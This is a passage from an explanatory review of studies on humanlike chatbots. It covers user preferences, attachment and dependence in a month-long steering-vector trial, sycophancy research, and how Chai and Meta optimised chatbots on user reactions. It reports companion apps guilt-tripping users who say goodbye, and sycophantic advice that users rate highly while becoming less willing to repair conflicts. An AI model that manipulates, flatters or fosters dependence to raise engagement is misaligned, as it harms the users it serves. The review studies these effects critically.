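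The percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers who checked it often disagreed with one another. But the difference between 32% and 0.5% is too large for this to matter much. Many of the people who wanted something "more humanlike" may have wanted a chatbot that followed the conversation better, and such a chatbot could have a low HumT score.

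In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the effect of making a chatbot more humanlike. They recruited 2,400 people in six countries and varied two sets of features. The presentation features were a name, a human emoji instead of a robot one, an informal tone and a varying response speed. The sociability features were more empathy and warmth, friendly follow-up questions and adaptation to the user's style. Each participant used a chatbot with one set, both or neither.

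With both sets, ratings of humanlikeness rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, while ratings of intelligence and competence did not change significantly. People also sent slightly more messages. This shows greater engagement but not necessarily greater approval, because the sociable chatbot asked more questions, and people can answer a question without enjoying the conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also point out that the chatbot and the user both wrote more, each encouraging the other.

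Trust did not change, as measured by a game in which each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number to the chatbot. The team tripled the points sent, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. However, participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, so someone might sensibly refuse to share money with it and still trust its advice on cooking.

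The results varied by country. In Brazil, people who used the humanlike versions were more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with a humanlike presentation but no added sociability lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthentic behaviour because they are familiar with humanlike machines. The version with both sets of features didn't seem significantly more human to Japanese participants, so they may have been reacting to a failed imitation.

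These national differences need confirmation. Each version had only about 100 users per country, too few to detect small effects reliably. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. About five of those 108 comparisons would pass the usual significance test by chance even if the versions had no effect. They therefore treat the country results as exploratory.

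### Companions, voices and dating profiles

In a study of Ami Chat, a talking companion for older people, participants who found the chatbot more humanlike were less inclined to use it in daily life. Researchers at the Singapore University of Technology and Design had 140 adults aged 60 to 89 try it and then answer questions about it, according to Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026). Participants were more inclined to use it if they found it authentic, meaning genuine and responsive, or felt that talking to it was like talking to a friend.

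The study doesn't fully support the headline, because everyone used the same chatbot and nobody chose between a companion that pretended to be human and one that didn't. The chatbot, Ami, was also already fairly humanlike. It spoke aloud in short, colloquial phrases and appeared as a cartoon of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman.

The statistics may also explain part of the negative result. A chatbot that feels authentic and friend-like usually seems more human as well. If the analysis compared people who found Ami equally authentic and friend-like, as this kind of study often does, the remaining differences in humanlikeness might mostly reflect the stranger aspects of the imitation. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, gave a similar interpretation, saying that "being socially engaging is not the same as being human-like".

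In an earlier pilot, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents*, Sou, Lau and colleagues (2025) had 32 people aged 66 to 85 use Ami for about 20 minutes. The quality of social interaction with the chatbot was a significant predictor in their analysis. Neither study included younger people, so neither shows that older people differ from younger ones.

The results for voice assistants are more favourable. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) describes a survey of 277 people who used assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Users who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more. Those who enjoyed it more perceived less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas, one of the researchers, thinks people who feel comfortable with an assistant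 pay less attention to the technology behind it.

This survey can't show that the humanlike voice caused the enjoyment. People who already like their assistant may describe it more generously, and those who disliked theirs may have stopped using it before the survey. The link with perceived risk still matters, since users could rate a humanlike assistant higher partly because they have stopped thinking about its drawbacks.

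People also seem to respond well to humanlike text in romantic settings. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026) had 307 people rate ten answers from a potential partner's dating profile. A language model had written all the answers, but the researchers told participants that the partner was either a human or an AI. The label made no significant difference to how close participants felt to the partner. Their reactions depended on how good and how humanlike they found the answers.

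The researchers controlled the label but not how humanlike each person found the text, so people who already liked the answers might have judged them more human for that reason. The result for the label is more reliable, and it suggests that telling users they are talking to an AI may do little to reduce the appeal of humanlike writing. But people read dating profiles to find someone they like, so the result may not apply to users who want help with a task such as editing a spreadsheet.

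### Why the results differ

| Study | People and setting | What "humanlike" meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, datasets | Over 400,000 examples, mainly general-purpose use | Wording typical of a particular speaker | Preferred replies slightly less humanlike |
| Cheng and colleagues, direct comparison | Prolific workers, 500 prompts | The same | No significant preference |
| Rahman and Desai | 150 people planning a trip | Stronger personality traits | Medium level best |
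| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, survey | 1,100 people, everyday chat | Whatever each person took it to mean | 76% wanted more |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, experiment | 2,400 people, everyday chat | Name, informal style, varying speed, warmth | More messages, no more trust |
| Ami Chat, in Asian Scientist | 140 older adults, companionship | Each user's impression | Linked to less intention to use |
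| Voice assistants, in KU News | 277 existing users | Each user's impression | Linked to more enjoyment |
| Szczuka and colleagues | 307 people, dating profiles | Each reader's impression | Linked to more closeness |

The task explains part of the pattern. The evidence for plain replies comes mainly from requests for information, where pleasantries delay the answer. Humanlike text did best in the dating study, where the social impression was what mattered most. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) gives a small example from a study in which people could adjust a chatbot's personality to suit the task. For an emotional task, one participant chose settings including decency and vibrancy, and said the result was almost like talking to "a trusted friend".

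But the task can't fully explain these preferences. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred replies were less humanlike even for life advice, a fairly personal subject. Ami Chat was a companion, yet people who found it humanlike tended to be less interested in using it. In these settings, people may want a chatbot to be attentive and responsive without wanting it to talk like a person.

The amount of humanlikeness also matters. Participants disliked both the robotic replies that Cheng and colleagues obtained by instruction and the exhausting trip planner. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found a similar preference for a moderate amount in a month-long trial. If this pattern is general, people who have just used a restrained chatbot may ask for more personality, while people used to an effusive one may ask for less. Rahman and Desai report that several commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7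 Sonnet, had agreeableness scores near the top of the scale. Users of those models might welcome a version that is less warm but not cold.

Culture probably affects how people rate humanlike replies, but the studies can't yet show how much. Cheng and colleagues analysed only English text, using a model that reflects American English. PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, but the reported demographic checks did not compare countries. In the survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the wish for more humanlike AI was stronger in countries culturally further from the United States. A company that collected ratings mainly from Americans could therefore underestimate how much users elsewhere want a humanlike chatbot.

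These results are hard to combine mainly because "humanlike" has different meanings across them. Cheng and colleagues measured how a reply was worded, while many participants in the ten-country survey were thinking about how well the chatbot kept up with the conversation. A chatbot can do well on both by understanding the question and answering it at once in plain language. None of the experiments varied only whether the chatbot claimed feelings or experiences, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues prevented theirs from claiming a body or emotions. Their participants never tried a chatbot with an invented inner life, so the 76% result doesn't support giving a chatbot one.

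## Whether the preference lasts and serves users

In a month-long trial, people's preference for a relationship-seeking chatbot shrank by more than half but did not disappear. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on participants' wellbeing, although participants became more attached to them than to colder versions. Single-session studies of preference can't detect such changes.

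Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but many people open a social media app out of habit and close it ten minutes later without having enjoyed it. Ratings mostly measure liking, while return visits also reflect wanting, so a company that collects both may be measuring two different things.

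### Five versions of one chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a steering vector to make five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They chose this method over written instructions, which are simpler, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. The team tested both methods with simulated users who asked for a friendlier or more tool-like manner halfway through a conversation. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered versions shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

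A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and between layers it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. The steering vector is another list of the same length. At one chosen layer, the team added a multiple of it to the activations:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

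Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose, the multiple of v added to the model. Negative doses subtract the vector, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used language models to write about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and the others less probable, and subtracting it did the opposite. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different doses of the vector. They found the chatbot more sociable, warm and humanlike at higher doses, while its coherence stayed about the same.

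However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its average score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but the friendlier versions probably still agreed with users more often. Participants who liked them may have enjoyed the agreement as well as the friendliness.

### Ratings over a month

The main trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race. Each participant talked to one randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half debated UK policy. After each conversation, they rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was, from 0 to 100.

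Participants found the moderately relationship-seeking version, λ = 0.5, the most appealing. They rated the strongest version lower, which fits an uncanny valley effect. The trial tested only five values of λ, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3.

The main results compare the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones and leave out the ordinary model at λ = 0. They therefore measure the advantage of a friendly chatbot over a deliberately cold one, which is probably larger than its advantage over a neutral one.

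Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points from the first session to the last. Ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6 points in total. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time.

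The trial was too short to show whether the preference would last. If both trends had continued in a straight line, the lead would have disappeared a little over two weeks after the trial ended. But people often get used to something quickly at first and then more slowly, so a small preference could also last for years. Either way, a company that measured only first sessions would have found a lead almost three times as large as the one at the end of the month.

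On helpfulness, however, the relationship-seeking versions scored only 0.2 points higher on average, and the uncertainty range allows an advantage of at most about 2.3 points. The result stayed stable over the month. This may help explain why annotators in the large preference datasets, many of whom were comparing answers to requests for information, showed no preference for a humanlike tone. A company would have little reason to make its model friendlier if it asked users which reply was more helpful, but a clear reason if it asked which was more engaging, especially if it asked early.

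The topic of conversation had a similar short-lived effect. In the first session, people who discussed emotional topics rated the AI 2.6 points more engaging than those who debated policy. Averaged over the month, the difference in engagement was no longer significant, and the people who discussed emotional topics rated the AI 4.3 points less helpful.

### Growing attachment

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking participants each Friday whether they were sad that the week's conversations were over. They call this sadness separation distress. They also asked about other signs of attachment, such as feeling understood and wishing to consult the AI between sessions. The table gives the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

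| What participants reported | Lead of relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | 7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | 5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | 10.3 |
| Sadness at the end of the week's conversations | 6.0 |
| Relying on the AI | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
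| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |

Attachment and the wish for future companionship also peaked at the moderate dose, the version people liked best. A developer looking only at ratings would not have seen that liking and attachment could later diverge.

Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. In the first three weeks, the question was about a weekend break, while in the fourth it was about the conversations ending. Some of the increase may therefore reflect the end of the study rather than a growing desire for the AI's company.

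Participants felt less understood and less connected as the weeks went on, and the decline was faster with relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues argue that these declines make this case different from friendships, which also lose their early excitement. People who used the relationship-seeking versions still felt more understood on average over the month. They may have been losing an early illusion of closeness, or they may have run out of new things to discuss in short, scheduled conversations.

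The team also looked for attachment in participants' behavior. At the end of the study, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the AI and could either finish immediately or stay, unpaid, to say goodbye to it. Forty-four percent chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left. But users of the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly overall. Among users of the coldest version who said goodbye, 15.8% felt more negative about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

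In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the same five versions and answered a survey roughly a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so those willing to commit to a month may have differed from the start. People may also feel they should say goodbye out of politeness after twenty conversations but not after one.

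The month-long trial also increased people's interest in AI companionship, while a single session with a relationship-seeking version had no significant effect. This suggests the interest develops through repeated contact. However, the researchers questioned the month-long participants right after their last conversation and the others a month after their only one, so the difference could partly reflect how long each group had been away from the AI.

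### Wanting more while liking less

Averages can't show whether liking and wanting diverged within the same person, so Kirk and colleagues estimated separate liking and wanting trends for each participant. They sorted participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less fit what Kirk and colleagues call a dependency profile. This figure includes people who used the relationship-avoiding versions, so it is not the share of users that a friendly chatbot made dependent. It also counts people only by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell, so a slight decline in liking counts as much as a steep one.

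In the table, wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of participants would show both by chance (0.682 × 0.411). The observed share was lower, at 23%, so liking and wanting tended to move together. That share therefore doesn't establish that a special process of dependency was involved, although it may have been in some of these people.

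The comparison between versions is more informative because Kirk and colleagues assigned people to them at random. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more fitted the dependency profile, an increase of about 4 percentage points. When people also discussed emotional topics, as users of companion apps typically do, the increase was one in 11, or about 9 points, compared with people who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding version. These effects are modest for an individual, but a 4-point increase among 100 million users would mean 4 million more people fitting the profile. The trial can't show how many of them would be harmed.

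### No measurable gain in wellbeing

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connections and general wellbeing before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking made no significant difference to either score.

The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a narrow range of uncertainty from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. An effect at either end of that range would move an average person past about 2% of the others. For social health, the estimate was 0.04, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. The trial found no evidence that friendly chatbots improve people's lives, or that they made the average participant lonelier or more depressed.

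People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking version, by about 2.5 points, but this boost shrank over the month. Discussing emotional topics left people with marginally worse emotional health than debating policy (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with the single-session participants, those who debated policy had improved and those who discussed their feelings had not changed. This suggests that emotional conversations took the place of something slightly more beneficial rather than doing harm. However, as with the comparison for goodbyes, people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, which weakens the evidence.

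People spent less than three and a half hours with the AI, over twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, which makes the lack of an effect less surprising. Someone who spends that long with a companion every evening could be affected very differently. The researchers also set the schedule and paid people to keep to it, and about 91% of those who started stayed until the end. Outside a study, people can leave a chatbot they find tiresome, or talk for as long as they like to one they enjoy or feel drawn to. Assigning use makes the comparison between versions fair, but it takes away people's choice of how much to talk, which is how excessive use would develop.

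All the results also come from one model, much smaller than the leading commercial systems of the time. A more capable model might keep a friendly manner interesting for longer by remembering more or telling better jokes. But half of the participants in this trial talked to an AI that remembered earlier conversations, and although they clearly noticed the memory, it did not change how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the AI.

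Participants enjoyed the friendly versions more, even after a month, and suffered no measurable harm. If enjoyment counts as a benefit, the ratings correctly favored those versions. But engagement ratings would be a poor guide for a developer that wants to reduce loneliness, since the friendlier versions scored higher on engagement and had no clear effect on social health.

### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

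In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search more than three million real-world conversations for emotional cues such as pet names and expressions of affection. They concentrated on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode heavily. Even in this group, most users rarely or never produced these cues, though a small number did so in more than half of their conversations.

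Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 of these heavy users over three months. Emotional cues declined or stayed about the same in most people's conversations, but became more common for a small minority. In a survey of just over 4,000 users, heavy users were slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset when its voice or personality changed. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. Growing attachment seems to be unusual among users of a general-purpose chatbot, and could easily be hidden in an average across all of them.

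The same team ran a randomised trial. Of the 2,539 people who signed up, 981 completed four weeks of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants used either text, a voice with an engaging personality or a voice with a more distant, professional one. The researchers also gave some participants personal topics and others practical topics, and let the rest talk about anything.

The October 2025 revision of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant effects of the chatbot versions or topics assigned in the trial. An early summary had reported several advantages for the voice versions, including less loneliness and less emotional dependence, after accounting for how long people used them. In the revised report, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

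The lack of an effect fits the small differences in wellbeing that Kirk and colleagues found, but this trial was a weaker test of humanlike behaviour. The classifiers detected more emotional cues in replies from the text version, supposedly the plain option, than in those from the engaging voice. The engaging voice showed more of these cues than the neutral one, but its users did not clearly respond with more emotion.

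The people who talked to the chatbot longest in this trial socialised less and reported more emotional dependence by the end. In a usage log they would look like the most satisfied customers, which matters for companies that select models by engagement. Among participants who could talk about anything, heavier users also devoted more of their conversations to small talk. The most common condition among the top tenth of users was the engaging voice with no assigned topic.

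But the link is fairly weak, and its cause is unclear. The correlation between total time with the chatbot and the change in socialising was −0.22, so time spent accounted for about 5% of the variation. Longer use still predicted less socialising after Fang and colleagues adjusted for how social people had been at the start. But someone whose partner moved out in the second week might see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more, without either change causing the other. On average, participants became less lonely and socialised less over the month. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

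### When people approve of replies that may not serve them

The strongest evidence that people can approve of replies that don't serve their interests comes from research on sycophancy rather than tone. In both experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people considered a conflict with another person and received advice from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who received sycophantic advice rated it higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again, but were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.

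One possible reason is that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to discuss that person's point of view. A user who feels wronged by a friend might hear only why the anger is justified, find this very helpful and never learn how the quarrel looked to the friend. A rating given at the end of the conversation would reflect the user's satisfaction but not the effect on the friendship.

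These were stated intentions, so the experiments don't show that any friendships ended. Repairing a conflict also isn't always in a person's interest, for example when the other person is abusive. And the experiments compared whether the AI took the user's side, so they can't show that a friendly AI that disagreed when necessary would harm people. The result is relevant to humanlike replies mainly because friendliness and agreement often increase together, as they did with the steering vector and in the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained.

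Anthropic, which develops Claude, found a similar pattern in real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an exchange will distort what users believe or value, or lead them to act against their own judgment. Conversations where this risk was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This held for every type of disempowerment the researchers examined and every subject area.

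This evidence resembles the approval data companies collect more closely than any of the trials do, because the ratings came from ordinary users with problems of their own. But each rating covered a whole conversation rather than a single reply, so someone might have given a thumbs-up for a useful explanation at the start despite a troubling exchange later. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a better reply. People who bring emotional problems to a chatbot may be more grateful for any answer, in which case a reply that protected their independence might have received just as many thumbs-up. The analysis shows that positive ratings don't reliably screen out such conversations, but not that users prefer them.

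Engagement signals can also mislead by counting responses that people give reluctantly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted with companions on apps including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and then said it was leaving. Two people sorted the manipulative replies into six types. In one type, the companion implied that the user's leaving would hurt it. In another, it pressed the user to answer questions.

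Suppose a user says good night and the companion replies, "You're leaving already? Did I do something wrong?" The user may write back to reassure it, or out of irritation or curiosity. Any of these makes the conversation longer, and a company that trains on length will count the reply as a success, even though the user may think less of the app. Because GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, this audit shows how the apps behave but not how people feel about that behavior. Still, it identifies a kind of reply that could prolong conversations while lowering users' opinion of the app. The reply has to be humanlike to have this effect, because a program that doesn't claim to have feelings can't make anyone feel guilty for leaving.

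### Attachment, addiction or ordinary use

Many researchers are more cautious about describing such behaviour as dependence. A 2026 review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found that most of its studies on emotional dependence used concepts and questionnaires from addiction research, even when they were examining attachment. Only three of the eight studies measured the emotional relationship itself. Attachment can look like addiction on these questionnaires. A person who misses a chatbot during an outage might report something resembling withdrawal, although people also miss friends, pets and radio programmes without being addicted to them.

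*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises a related problem. Some questionnaires don't distinguish emotional dependence from relying on a chatbot as a tool. A programmer who can't finish a project without a chatbot might score as dependent, even without feeling anything for it. Other questionnaires measure closeness to the AI but not signs of dependence, such as losing control over one's use, so high scores could reflect a harmless fondness.

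This criticism applies in part to Kirk and colleagues' trial. Sadness that a week's conversations are over is a reasonable sign of wanting, but the trial measured it with a single question, which is little evidence of whether a person has trouble stopping or neglects other parts of life. The researchers don't claim to have diagnosed addiction. They point out that greater doses of an addictive substance usually increase dependence, while the most relationship-seeking AI put people off. They consider it more likely that heavy use would crowd out better activities, but they did not measure this.

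Better measures are beginning to appear. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-question scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. The scale separately scores emotional closeness to an AI, using it in place of human contact, and treating it with respect or moral concern, so someone could score high on closeness without replacing any friends. The editorial also proposes testing whether a person can adapt when a particular AI relationship changes or ends. By that standard, a strong bond would be a problem only if losing it caused lasting distress or disrupted everyday life. The editorial presents this as an idea to investigate, not an established disorder.

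The reviews also do not show that humanlike design is harmless. In the studies that *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* covers, people with more problematic use tended to see the AI as warm, trustworthy, emotionally intelligent or sentient. These are correlations, so a warm manner could encourage excessive use, or heavy use could lead people to see the chatbot as warmer.

Users also report benefits, sometimes alongside the problems. *Human 2.0?*, a review, describes a study of Reddit posts and interviews with 21 Replika users. Users said their AI friends reduced loneliness and were always available, but could become addictive. In a follow-up survey, people who relied too much on such apps were lonelier and more afraid of social judgment, yet they also felt that the relationship improved their wellbeing. Any ratings they gave the app would probably be high and might reflect genuine comfort,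 but the company could not tell from them that these people relied on the app too much.

Evidence on loneliness is mixed. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* reports that in a large study of Japanese adults, people who used AI companions had higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among the loneliest. Other studies link intensive use to lower wellbeing, especially in people who disclose a lot to the chatbot and have little support from other people. Dong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 21 papers found that loneliness and chatbot use each predicted more of the other.

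These results are compatible if companion chatbots help some lonely people and further isolate others. A person recovering from a bereavement might use one to get through a few bad months, while someone with severe social anxiety might use it to avoid meeting anyone. The near-zero average in Kirk and colleagues' trial could result from small effects in opposite directions. Both users might also give the chatbot a thumbs-up and return every day, so a company that trains on those signals would reward the same replies in both cases.

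## What happened when companies optimised for user reactions

Companies that trained or selected chatbots on users' reactions got more of those reactions. Users of Chai Research's app talked for longer, and more of them came back. Meta's users pressed the heart button more often, and its chatbot became more cheerful and started saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving. Neither company measured how humanlike the replies became, so the evidence for that comes from their tone and printed examples. Even a slight preference for humanlike replies could matter, as a short calculation shows.

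### How training amplifies a slight preference

Suppose a chatbot writes two types of reply, humanlike and plain, that are equally good in every other way. The reward model scores the humanlike type higher by a gap d. Before training, a share q of the replies are humanlike, and afterwards a share p. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the p that maximises

p × d − b × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

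The first term is the extra reward from humanlike replies. The expression in square brackets measures how far the model has drifted. It is zero when p equals q and grows as the two move apart, and b is the price of drifting. At the best value of p, a slightly higher share would gain exactly as much reward as it cost in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(d/b)

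Training therefore multiplies the odds of a humanlike reply by e^(d/b).

If 20% of replies are humanlike at first, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A 55% win rate gives a gap of 0.20, so with b = 0.1 the multiplier is e², or about 7.4. The odds rise to about 1.85, which is a share of 65%. If the developer then treats the trained model as the new starting point and repeats the process with the same preference, the share reaches 93%. The penalty matters as much as the preference does:

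| Penalty strength b | Odds multiplied by | Share after one round | Share after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% | over 99% |

The formula also applies when users prefer less humanlike replies. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the less humanlike model won 200 of the decided prompts and the original won 180, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.11. If that slight and statistically uncertain preference were real, one round with b = 0.1 would reduce the humanlike share from 20% to about 8%.

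The most doubtful assumption is that the preference stays constant. Users might choose a friendly reply 55% of the time when one reply in five is friendly, but tire of friendliness when nearly all replies are friendly. The formula also covers only how often a type of reply appears. Real training can also make each reply friendlier, and in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, ratings peaked at a moderate level. A reward model that had learned this pattern would stop favouring extra friendliness beyond the peak, but one trained only on mildly friendly replies would have to extrapolate and might keep raising the score.

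The second round changes the model only if the developer measures the penalty from the first round's result instead of from the original model. The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the gap correctly, that training runs until it reaches the best p, and that no other reward favours the opposite behaviour. Developers usually combine several rewards, so the table shows what a slight preference could do if no other reward opposed it.

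### Longer conversations at Chai

In the Chai experiments of 2023, Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model that was small even then. They trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland. After that, they did not train the chatbot any further. It generated four replies to each message, and a reward model selected which one the user saw.

The reward model learned from what users did. Under one scheme, a reply counted as a success if the user kept talking, and under another it counted as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different reply. A third scheme used ratings of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies. These ratings contained little information, since 84% were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. One that steered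 away from one-star and two-star replies lengthened them by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding outstanding ones.

Selecting for continued conversation worked much better. With 12 million training examples, it made the average conversation 51% longer than it was for the same chatbot without a reward model. Irvine and colleagues give "up to 70%" in their summary, but the results they describe in detail reach about 54%, and that figure includes a switch to a different version of GPT-J. Several other results still have an "X" in place of a number, so the paper warrants some caution.

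The averages also leave out every conversation of more than 100 messages, because a few very long ones made the mean unstable. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of conversations on the app ran to more than 500 messages. The main measure of success therefore excluded the heaviest use, where dependence would be most likely to show.

Irvine and colleagues tested whether users came back by giving separate groups of new users a chatbot with different reward models for 30 days. The table compares each version with the chatbot without a reward model.

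| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that raised retention by more than 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%, although the summary attributes that gain to conversations up to 70% longer. The model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, keeping people talking appears to be different from bringing them back. Someone may continue a conversation because the chatbot misunderstood them, while someone who accepts the first reply is probably content with it.

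The retention gains are relative, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rate. If, for example, 10 in 100 new users remained after a month without the reward model, a 30% gain would mean that 13 remained with it.

None of this shows that users rewarded humanlike replies. Irvine and colleagues did not measure warmth, tone or claims of feelings. The chatbots played characters, so all four drafts were probably humanlike already, and the reward model may have favoured the most coherent draft or the one with the best plot twist. Factors unrelated to personality also affected conversation length. For example, adding one second of delay reduced it by 3%.

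Choosing among drafts limits how much the reward model's preference can change what users see. If 20% of drafts are humanlike and the reward model picks a humanlike one from each set of four whenever it can, users will see a humanlike reply 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The limit disappears if the company trains the chatbot on the winning replies and repeats the process, which Irvine and colleagues named as their next step.

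### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues trained the chatbot itself. They chose heart reactions partly for their link with continued use. To measure this link, they looked at new users' first day with the Meta AI chatbot and checked whether the same people were active between days 8 and 14, accounting for how many messages and image requests each person had sent on the first day.

Users whose share of hearted replies was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up ratings and 7% lower for thumbs-down ratings. The link with hearts may not be causal, because somebody who is already enthusiastic about chatbots will probably both press the heart and come back.

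The effect is also smaller than it sounds. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a difference of 10 percentage points is a hundred times the average rate. If 20% of users normally stayed, 8% higher odds of staying would raise that share to about 21%.

Han and colleagues used the hearts to train a small version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, to predict whether a reply would receive one. They trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They raised the share of hearted examples to 10%, because in ordinary traffic a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart".

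On 5,000 later conversations, the resulting reward model scored a hearted reply higher than one without a heart about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, even though users often gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct.

A user who gives a reply a heart isn't comparing it with another reply. To test how much this matters, the team took a public set of paired choices, kept only one reply from each pair and trained a reward model on those. It was about 3% less accurate at ranking replies than a model trained on the full pairs. This suggests that a model can learn to compare replies from separate reactions, at least when the labels originally came from comparisons. Users' hearts didn't, so the loss of accuracy could be larger with real reactions.

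Han and colleagues had the reward model score ten earlier chatbots on the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each chatbot's average score with the change in hearts when it went live. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could tell before a release whether a new version would receive more hearts or fewer. With only ten chatbots, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful.

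However, none of the ten had been trained on the score. A score can predict hearts across ordinary versions but stop predicting them once a model learns to raise it, so the correlation could not show that the reward model was safe to train on. The correlation also concerns only hearts, and if people give hearts to pleasant but unhelpful replies, even a perfect predictor of hearts will score those replies highly.

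### Three versions of Meta AI

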